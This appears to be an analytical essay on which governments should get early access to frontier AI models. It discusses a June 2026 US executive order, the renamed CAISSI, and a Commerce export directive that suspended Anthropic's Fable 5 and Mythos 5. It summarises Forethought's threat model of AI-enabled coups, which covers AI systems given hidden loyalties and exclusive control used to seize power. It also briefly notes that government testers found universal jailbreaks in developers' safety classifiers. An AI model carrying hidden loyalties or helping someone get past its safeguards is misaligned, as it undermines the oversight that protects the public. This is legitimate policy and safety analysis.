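# Which governments should get guaranteed early access to frontier AI: the home state, its allies or an international body

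## What guaranteed access means and who could receive it

Guaranteed access is a proposal to give one or more governments a right, by law, treaty or contract, to use new frontier AI models once they work but before anyone else outside the developer can use them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The aim is to keep a developer's insiders, the executives and staff who can use its models first, from having sole command of them. The proposal does not settle which governments should hold the right. Most of the leading developers are American companies, so its supporters have to choose between the United States alone, the United States with chosen allies, and an international body.

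### Use inside the company before release

Developers rarely release a model as soon as they finish training it. Staff first test it, add safeguards and, increasingly, use it on the company's own projects. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collected the little public evidence of such use. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. For later models, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that staff "widely used" its Mythos model late in development, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as models that their developers appear to have used before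 the public could.

A company may delay a release for safety reasons. OpenAI reported that it spent the six months before GPT-4's release on safety research, risk assessment and further iteration. Companies also have commercial reasons to wait, and Stix and colleagues give two. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more in the company's own laboratory than on the market, and a company that expects the first firm to reach human-level AI to take the whole market has reason to hide its progress. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected public release. One participant thought that companies would keep the strongest model for themselves and sell cheaper ones trained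 to imitate it. Others said that the need for revenue, leaks and a culture of boasting about capabilities push the other way. Predictions from 20 people are weak evidence, but they are not the only evidence.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources to report alarm among staff at both companies. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026), a Brazilian account of the same reporting, says the options under discussion include keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories and halting the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has announced such a decision for its next generation, and OpenAI released two new models for professional use a week before the Axios report. If the companies did keep future models inside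 the laboratories, their period of exclusive use would have no end date, and a government's "early" access would be the only access anyone outside the company had.

Insiders get a less restricted model as well as earlier access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares what employees and customers get from the same model. Customers reach it through an interface that meters and logs their use, and the model refuses harmful requests. Employees may have a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and some of them can rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to the company's code or let it launch training runs. Outsiders cannot easily find out about any of this, because a model used only inside the laboratory doesn't generate the user reports and press coverage that a model on sale does.

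A head start can also grow. Stix and colleagues give a rough calculation based on algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power to reach a given level of performance. They start from an estimate that efficiency triples each year, so it grows by a factor of 3ᵗ over *t* years. Then they suppose that a company uses a strong model for AI research and raises the yearly factor from 3 to 9. Efficiency now grows by a factor of 9ᵗ, which reaches 3 when *t* = 0.5, so the company makes a year's progress in six months. (They call this tripling the rate of progress, but the pace only doubles when the yearly factor triples from 3 to 9.) On the same assumptions, a company that withholds its best methods for six months is ahead of the public by a factor of about 1.7 at the old pace and 3 at the new one. The 9 is an assumption, so the result is not a forecast, but it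 illustrates why a delay that mattered little in 2023 could matter a great deal once models do much of the research.

### Kinds of access

Governments already use AI models in several ways, most of which fall well short of what the proposal asks for. With commercial access, a ministry buys the same product as other customers, after release and with the same safeguards. Evaluation access lets officials use a model only to test its capabilities, risks and safeguards. Early operational access lets officials use a model for government work, such as analysing intelligence or drafting policy, before the developer releases it to others.

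Charnock and colleagues give a good example of evaluation access. Anthropic and OpenAI let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), attack non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The two government bodies found several ways through, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Both governments learned something valuable about the models but didn't gain a tool for their own work, so this kind of access does little about insiders' exclusive use, however early it begins.

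Cyber defence lies somewhere in between. A trusted partner, meaning an organisation approved to receive a restricted model before general release, may use it for one narrow kind of operational work, finding and repairing flaws in its own systems. Much of the American policy of 2026, including the June executive order, concerns models with strong cyber capabilities, and a right to use a model for patching does not imply a right to use it for every purpose.

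Access also differs in how secure it is. Guaranteed access rests on a law, treaty or contract, while revocable access lasts only as long as the developer or its home state (the country whose law governs the developer) wants it to. Stix and colleagues mention both kinds in passing when they list "government partners" among the groups that might use a model before release, noting that a government may require access or a company may grant it voluntarily.

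Access can also differ in where the model runs. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's or host's computers, and the recipient sends requests and receives answers. The recipient could instead get the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can copy and run. A host can log requests, limit their volume and cut a user off. A government that holds the weights can use the model without anyone's permission and retrain it to remove its safeguards, but it has to protect its copy from theft for as long as the model is dangerous, and the developer cannot take the copy back. At least one American bill, the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would by Kwon and Casper's account let federal regulators request a developer's code, data and model weights, although the regulators would first have to know which companies to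 ask.

A foreign government may have a treaty right to use a hosted model, but the home state can still order the host to cut off access and leave the dispute to diplomats. The foreign government avoids this dependence only if it has the model's weights or the host is outside the home state's control. Even a secure right may be worth little unless it specifies a share of computing power, because the strongest results often come from running many copies of a model or running one for a long time.

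### Exclusive access as a route to a coup

The fullest argument against leaving powerful models in few hands is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. The paper concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and it states that the systems of April 2025 fell far short of this. It describes three dangers: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that help a small group seize power. The third danger bears most directly on who should receive a model.

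The authors argue that if everybody had such capabilities, rival groups could keep each other in check, and a small group would still struggle to take over a country. But they expect access to narrow, both between AI projects and within them. Rising costs will leave fewer projects at the frontier, the first to automate AI research may get far ahead of the rest, and a government may merge the remaining projects into one national programme. Inside each project, security rules will keep the most dangerous capabilities from ordinary staff, who may lose their jobs to the models anyway. Chief executives can exempt themselves from such rules, and heads of state and generals may be able to demand access on grounds of national security.

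On this account, a person with sole use of such systems could develop weapons in secret, hack into an automated army, or outmanoeuvre every opponent. Davidson explains the last possibility most clearly in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. A head of state who dismantles a democracy from within usually spends years manoeuvring against courts, legislators and rivals. If he controls powerful AI and can deny his opponents anything similar, he has a large strategic advantage in that struggle, even without robot soldiers.

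The argument's first step, that wide access would preserve a balance, holds only where a capability helps defenders as much as attackers, and the paper's proposal for wide sharing excludes military capabilities. The later steps rely on invented scenarios and the history of coups without AI, which is unavoidable when writing about an unprecedented event. The claim about concentration has better support, because companies are known to use models before release and their employees are known to have versions that customers lack. One can accept that claim, and want some outside check on the concentration, without a settled view on how likely a coup is.

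Sharing access also risks letting dangerous capabilities reach terrorists or hostile states. Forethought weighs this risk against the risk of not sharing for four possible groups of recipients.

| Who can use a dangerous capability | Forethought's assessment |
|---|---|
| No one | Safe only if nobody can get round the guardrails; a person who did would become the sole holder |
| One actor | Very high risk of a coup; strongly advised against |
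| Several trusted actors | Recommended for capabilities too dangerous to publish, with several parties monitoring their use |
| Everyone | Does most to prevent exclusive access, and suits most capabilities, but would spread the dangerous ones |

The "one actor" in the second row can be a government. The paper counts heads of state and military officials among the most likely plotters, alongside the leaders of AI projects. In one of its scenarios, a government centralises AI development for national security, a few senior officials including the president keep the best cyber capabilities to themselves, and the president uses them to seize the army's robots and dismiss the legislature. Guaranteeing access only to a president's office would add one more powerful person to the insiders. If the government then shut out the company's own staff, that person could be the only one left with access.

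For this reason the recommended recipients are many and independent of each other. They include auditors, AI safety institutes, and both the executive and the legislature, with people from more than one party. The advice also changes with the capability:

- Military capabilities should not spread widely, but several government bodies should oversee their development and use.
- Cyber capabilities should go first to those who secure critical systems, especially in AI projects and the military, under close watch, because a person asked to repair flaws could quietly exploit them. Wider release follows once the most important systems are safe.
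- Capabilities in AI research should go to employees from several teams, to auditors and to evaluation bodies, so that nobody can build hidden loyalties into a model that others are unable to detect.
- Strategy capabilities, including political planning and persuasion, should be public where possible. Where they are not, the recipients should include all political parties and foreign governments.

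Only the last case names foreign governments as users. An appendix widens the entry to "trusted foreign governments and international organisations" and adds that trusted recipients should have the same level of access as the head of state and the project's executives. Allies have smaller roles elsewhere in the paper. The authors would like allied nations to help oversee any centralised project, and they cite the wartime Quebec Agreement on nuclear weapons as a model for sharing decisions between countries. When a capability is too sensitive to share, they want several trusted parties to at least be able to read the logs of its use.

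Advice sorted by capability is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same weights may be used to plan a campaign, write an exploit and design an experiment. A government that receives the whole model for its strategic advice also receives its cyber capabilities, unless the host can block them reliably. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, one approach under consideration at OpenAI and Anthropic would create a similar separation by offering advanced systems through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications without releasing their full capabilities. It is uncertain whether such barriers would hold against a determined state, given what government testers have already found in the companies' classifiers. A host can at least try to block capabilities while it runs the model itself, but this is close to hopeless once a recipient has the weights.

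### The possible recipients, and how to judge them

In the home-state design, only the country whose law governs the developer has the right to early access. An allied design extends that right to foreign states that the home state selects or a treaty names. An international design gives it to an organisation that answers to many member states, which might use the model itself, supervise others' use, or pass access on to its members. Each design has better and worse versions. Home-state access could go to a single security agency or to several branches of government, and an allied right could be a binding treaty or a non-binding promise in an official letter.

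The first of three tests for comparing them is legitimacy, which depends on who authorised the access and to whom the users answer. An act of a legislature, a presidential order and a private contract are different kinds of authority. Answering to a court or a parliamentary committee also differs from answering only to the official who authorised the access. If the same person grants the access, uses it and supervises it, no one else is in a position to object.

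Every recipient adds people who could let secrets be stolen or the model be misused. It also adds people who could do harm using access they are authorised to have, which ordinary security measures are not designed to prevent. The model's weights are the most valuable thing a thief could take, but a list of unrepaired software flaws that the model has found is also worth stealing, as is knowledge of how to defeat its safeguards. Stix and colleagues note that outsiders might copy a model, run hidden jobs on a company's machines, or misuse a model through the interface meant for customers.

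The third test concerns entrenchment, which happens when a temporary lead in AI becomes a lasting advantage for one country. The test is whether a design widens or narrows the gap between countries, which depends on the countries compared and the kind of access. Allied access narrows the gap between the United States and its allies but may widen the gap between all of them and everyone else. A right to test a model barely changes the gap, whereas a right to use it for research could change it a lot if progress compounds as in the calculation above.

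The best argument for giving access only to the home state is that it can enforce the right and keep the number of people with access small. It has legal power over the company and staff with security clearances, and its courts and legislature can supervise the officials involved. It also doesn't need to negotiate a treaty first, which matters if a dangerous model is months away. Forethought's advice on military capabilities also supports this option, provided that "the government" means several bodies and not one office.

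Allies can offer a check that domestic officials cannot. A president can dismiss an agency head and pressure legislators of his own party, but he cannot dismiss another country's government. If that government has AI advice as strong as the home state's, it is harder to deceive and better able to help those who resist. This check works only if the home state cannot withdraw access when the ally needs it. Allies also share networks and much of their software with the home state, so fixing flaws in only one country's systems leaves attackers a way in through the others.

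The case for an international body starts with the people the other designs leave out. Forethought warns that a coup in the leading AI country could give its leaders effective control of the rest of the world, so states with no developer and no alliance have as much to lose as anyone. An international right would give them a claim to the technology that does not depend on American favour. An international body also has less use for dangerous capabilities than any national government, since it has no elections to win and no army it could use against its citizens. It could use hosted access, monitored by many members, without ever holding the model weights.

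## Home government first: the United States executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed federal agencies to set up a way for developers to give the government their most capable models before other outsiders. Anthropic had revealed its Mythos model two months earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a preview version found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Mythos sped up officials' existing work on AI policy. Most of the order concerns defending American networks against AI-assisted hacking, while Section 3 covers access to the models.

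### Section 3, clause by clause

The published text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* assigns the work jointly to three departments: the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks; and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had 60 days and had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science and technology adviser and the Commerce Department.

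Section 3(a) requires a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model, but Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a legal commentary, reads it as including rulings on individual models. Skill in biology, persuasion or AI research doesn't count toward the threshold. A general-purpose model that excels at those will probably be good at hacking too, so the omission may matter little.

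Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The word "other" makes the government one of the trusted partners, so the 30 days end when the remaining partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Press accounts often describe the window as 30 days before public release, but the two dates can be far apart. Anthropic gave Mythos to roughly 50 organisations in April and, as Mondaq notes, announced an expansion to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order. By then the model had been limited to selected organisations for about two months. Organisations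 on the partner list may therefore get a head start on the public that is longer than the government's 30-day window.

The order has no criteria for choosing partners. Its stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it doesn't specify who decides when the developer and the officials disagree. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that such provisions could let an administration act against companies it is in conflict with. Tom's Hardware points out that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk shortly before the Mythos preview appeared, and that Anthropic was suing to overturn the label.

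Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A developer may decline to take part and release its model anyway. But the clause does not limit the government's other powers. Later in June the administration used one of them, export control, to take two Anthropic models off the market.

Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States or any other person. So even the home state doesn't have guaranteed access under the order. Developers can refuse to provide it, and a later president can cancel the order, as Trump did on his first day back in office with the AI order that President Biden had signed in October 2023.

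The order does not mention foreign governments. An allied ministry could benefit only if the developer and American officials agreed to treat it as a trusted partner. Nothing in the order forbids this, but the examples of infrastructure operators in section 2 are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and section 1 presents the whole effort in terms of "America First" cybersecurity and "global AI dominance". An ally whose request went unanswered would have no grounds for appeal under the order.

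### From 90 days to 30

The administration had considered stronger versions. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the White House was weighing a formal role in vetting all new models. Some officials wanted the government to have first access without the power to block a release, which is close to what the order provides. An early unsigned draft would have made vetting mandatory.

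Trump planned to sign a voluntary version on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, telling reporters that he disliked parts of it and worried about losing ground to China. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by a Washington lobbying firm, compares that draft with the signed order and finds two notable differences. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The draft also sent consultation directly to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses CAISI, whereas the signed order routes it through the Secretary of Commerce.

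Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and previously counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the industry had won little apart from the shorter window. Officials would still define a covered model and help pick the partners, and companies still feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory. The figures of 14, 30 and 90 days look more like bargaining positions than estimates of how long a proper test takes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways the scheme could fail, including a review too short to find the risks, narrow criteria and developers who stay out.

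### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline" but wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when it would take effect, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret but doesn't classify the framework, which lawmakers and other observers had expected to read.

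On 4 August officials reviewed the text with companies at the White House. Accounts differ on how settled the text was. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes a review of "the current draft" and is unsure whether the work had finished. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Together the two articles name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as attending, along with some smaller firms. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room for the discussion of the framework itself.

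No public list of participants exists. Agreeing at a staff-level meeting also commits a company to very little, because the scheme is voluntary and the government keeps the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, published in September, reports that neither the companies nor the administration has to disclose who took part or what the reviews found. OpenAI is the only developer that has clearly claimed to use the process since the framework was completed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the review "productive". Before August, when the framework did not yet exist, OpenAI had worked with the government ahead of its 9 July release of GPT-5.6, and Google had supplied an early version of a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. These episodes show that both companies were already cooperating with the government,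 but they are not evidence that either joined the framework.

This list is sometimes confused with the list of companies that signed a White House accord on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a plan for independent audits and internal controls. The signatories later agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. Companies that signed the accord made a promise about how they supervise themselves, which doesn't show that they give the government their models before release.

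Reporters have pieced together some of the framework's contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that it covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that the last two terms have no clear definition. Closed-source here means that the developer keeps the model's weights to itself. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This makes some sense, because the government can download an open model once it is released. Before release, though, the developer's staff have exclusive use of the model, as staff at any other developer do.

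According to Nolan, companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and officials from several agencies review them. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company limits its own employees' use. This limit goes further than the order towards ending insiders' sole control of a model, since they would have to give up some of that control during the review. But the reported rule applies only during the review, and a launch-ready model may already have been in use inside the company for months.

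The secrecy hampers the scheme itself. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies that missed the briefing may stay out because they know too little about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that even the companies that attended, which had sent back changes to a draft, were by then essentially working from memory. It also reported that the framework has no process for telling the public about incidents that models cause before release. Allied governments outside the process have no more information than anyone else outside it.

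### Testing a model and working with it

Most of the access the American government has publicly arranged is for evaluation. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let NIST "receive access to major new models" both before and after public release. Those two agreements made no provision for publishing the results.

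The executive order is less clear about which kind of access it creates. Section 3(b) has developers "provide the Federal Government with access", and it states a purpose for the trusted partners' access but not for the government's. Most coverage describes the 30 days as a time for testing, and the existence of a benchmark supports that reading. The section also makes the access subject to requirements on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and use, so the framework may well limit officials to testing, but outsiders cannot tell without its text.

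Operational use has a separate basis. Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the national security agencies to cooperate with AI companies so that security officials can widely use the strongest models. The passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes sets no date for access relative to public release, so it supports operational access but does not guarantee early access.

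Mythos is the main reported case of a government agency working with a restricted model. Business Standard reports that the administration wanted more federal agencies to use it to look for security flaws in their own networks. For the purposes of early access, this counts as operational use, because the agency is testing its networks rather than the model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove Anthropic from military work after a dispute over the company's limits on how its models may be used. Other parts of the government, including the NSA, kept working with the company, which shows that one part of a government can keep access while another tries to end it. Business Standard's report doesn't establish what NSA staff do with Mythos, and a defensive search for flaws would be a much narrower use than intelligence analysis or offensive hacking.

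The two kinds of access are hard to separate for cyber capabilities. The natural way to test whether a model can break into a common operating system is to let it try, and if it succeeds, the evaluator now knows of a real flaw. The NSA has reasons to want such flaws repaired and reasons to keep some for its own operations against foreign networks. Section 2 of the order sets up a clearinghouse, run with industry, to validate flaws and distribute patches, but Section 3 does not require anyone to send it the flaws found in a review. An agency with only evaluation access could therefore gain something of operational value, unless the framework's rules on use prevent it.

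### What a 30-day window is worth

A rough calculation helps to compare the early-access periods that officials and companies argued over. Suppose that the length of task a frontier model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. A government that gets each model *t* months before everyone else then has a model that can complete tasks 2^(*t*/4) times as long. If the public's best model can complete a ten-hour task, a government with a 30-day lead has one that can complete a task of nearly twelve hours. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster progress.

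| Head start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (sought by some in industry) | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 30 days (the signed order) | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 90 days (the May draft) | 1.34 | 1.67 | 2.79 |
| 4 months | 1.49 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

At the four-month rate, the cut from 90 days to 30 reduced the government's maximum lead over the public from about 67% to 19%. If a company kept a model in-house for six months today, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, its insiders would be ahead of the public by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. Officials who received the model only for the last 30 days would be ahead of the public by a factor of 1.19, but the insiders would still have been ahead of them by a factor of about 2.4. An access right that starts shortly before release therefore leaves most of the insiders' head start in place. To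 remove it, the right would have to start when the company begins to use the model internally.

These factors measure only the length of tasks. A government that can automate a twelve-hour task when others can automate only a ten-hour one does not have 19% more power. The extra two hours might be useless to it, or they might let the model complete an attack on a well-defended network that it otherwise could not. Progress also comes in jumps, because developers release models one at a time. During a given window, the government may have a system far ahead of anything in public use, or one that barely improves on its predecessor.

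What the recipient can do with the model matters at least as much. A testing team that is only allowed to run a benchmark gains almost no operational lead, however long its window. An intelligence agency with a large share of computing power could run thousands of copies for a month, but the formula counts that the same as one official with a single account. Government offices also take time to adopt new software, and 30 days may pass before staff have clearance to log in. If a rival company has an equally strong model in-house, exclusive early access to one model gives the government no lead over that company's insiders, even if it gives one over the public.

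A government that always gets models 30 days early stays ahead by a constant factor, 1.19 at the four-month rate, so its lead doesn't build on itself. It would if the government used early access to speed up the next round of research, or used a month of unmatched hacking to gain an advantage that others couldn't reverse. Neither is possible if access is really confined to testing. The order's short window is therefore weak evidence that home-state access entrenches American dominance, even though that dominance is the order's stated aim. A right to use the models operationally for months would be stronger evidence.

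### The argument for the home state alone

Supporters of home-only access can argue that somebody has to authorise the use of a dangerous model, and that an elected government has a better claim to do it than a company's executives. Americans can vote a president out, Congress can investigate agencies and withhold their money, and courts can stop officials who exceed their powers. An AI company's executives answer to its board and investors rather than to voters.

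The home state also has jurisdiction, so it can prosecute an employee who steals a model, search premises and stop a sale. A foreign ministry that learned of a developer's misconduct would have to ask Washington to act, as would an international body unless a treaty gave it the power to act itself. The American government also moved quickly in 2026, producing a framework in the 60 days that the order allowed. A group of states negotiating a treaty would struggle to match that speed.

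Keeping the list of recipients short also limits the risk of theft, which exists even within one government. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. Adding several allied agencies would increase the risk, and a host can protect one secure facility more easily than a dozen.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the case for reviewing AI models before release, noting that governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. She objects to the form that review has taken. Under export-control law, the government publishes the thresholds that bring a product under the rules, such as the bit length of an encryption key, but keeps its assessment methods secret. Developers can then work out their obligations,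 and critics can see when officials depart from the thresholds. De Mooy thinks AI review could work the same way, with a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by a classified test. Under the present arrangement, companies comply because they probably calculate that they would be worse off if they resisted.

This weakens the argument from elections. Voters elect the president, but they can't judge a framework they aren't allowed to read, and neither can lawmakers outside the process. Congress did not pass the order and has no part in the reviews. People outside the United States have no vote, although a misused cyber capability would affect them too. Section 3(c) also weakens the argument from jurisdiction, because it renounces compulsion in the area where the home state's legal powers are supposed to be an advantage.

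The short list of holders is harder to assess, since it is both the design's main security benefit and its main political danger. When fewer people can use a model, theft is less likely, but fewer people can notice or resist abuse. Section 3 involves several departments, but nobody with a formal role in the review would be independent of a president who wanted to misuse a model. The secretaries of the Treasury, War, Homeland Security and Commerce, the chief of staff, the cyber director and the science adviser all work for the president, who can dismiss them. Forethought advised including the legislature and people from more than one party, with access equal to the head of state's, but the order provides for neither.

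### CAISSI and the fear of executive capture

A technical agency with some distance from the White House could reduce this danger, even inside the executive branch. Its staff could test a model and publish the results, which would give Congress and the press evidence to use. CAISI was the natural candidate. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published on 8 November, describes the agency's state after it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

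Two former government officials told the agency's reporter, Garance Burke, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

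Critics quoted in the article fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry, but the article gives no instance of anyone changing a result. Both sources are anonymous, and the reporting line is informal. CAISSI was never fully independent, since it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. The new arrangement removes a layer of separation between the centre and the White House at a time when the centre has no settled leader who could defend it.

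The halt in publication may be the more serious loss. When an agency publishes its tests, other researchers can look for errors and ask why a risky model went ahead. Without publication, people outside the government can't tell whether the work is honest and competent, so even good work won't reassure them. Private evaluators are a poor substitute, because the companies that invite them can limit what they see or stop using them.

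The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science and technology advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership for the benefit of the American people. Others defend the change more directly, arguing that a centre closer to the president would gain prominence and perhaps money. That is plausible. An evaluator with $10 million a year faces companies with vastly greater resources, and it can't do much about a dangerous model if nobody in the White House listens to it. But more money and influence would address the centre's weakness without making it freer to report findings the president doesn't want to hear.

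The appointments to the new force suggest a focus on national security rather than public review. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also has a role. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that this frames model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. There are good reasons to keep the details of a working cyberattack secret, but they don't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners or the number of models reviewed.

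Congress could fix much of this without giving any foreign government access. The proposed FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, argues that this work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A separate AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. A statute could go further and give committee members from both parties, with cleared technical staff, the same access as the president's officials. That would make home-only access much better than it is now, but it would still depend on legislators being willing to confront a president of their own party and on the president obeying the statute.

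## Allies cut off: the June 2026 export directive on Anthropic's models

When Trump signed the executive order, allied governments had only revocable access to American frontier models. Anthropic planned to let organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos to defend their networks. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department stopped all foreign use of the company's two newest models.

### From 12 June to 1 July

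Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that find and fix flaws in important software.

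The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) puts the shutdown within hours of the letter, while Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) puts it a day later. Time zones may explain the difference, since the letter arrived at 11:21 p.m. Paris time.

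| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | General public, worldwide | Glasswing members |
| 12 June | First Commerce letter | None | None |
| 26 June | Second letter, with exemptions | None | Approved American organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | None | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | General public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks on adding others |

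Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed both letters. The second came two weeks after the first, not one week as stated in a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions would get access (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). All of them were American, so a French engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5, but France's cyber defenders could not.

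The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates the partial return of Mythos 5 to 30 June. According to Anthropic's more precise account, the government approved that return on 26 June and removed the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the first letter, but the foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5.

### How an export rule reached staff in the United States

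The Commerce Department usually controls exports by publishing a rule after public comment. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a licence for particular exports. Rozenshtein notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter applied to people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country. Sharing it with a French researcher in California is therefore an export to France, unless she is a permanent resident. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

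According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item may reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither the department nor the courts had ever used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

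Lawyers also called the directive a first because it controlled hosted access to a model. Fable 5's customers never received its weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted the export of some models' weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

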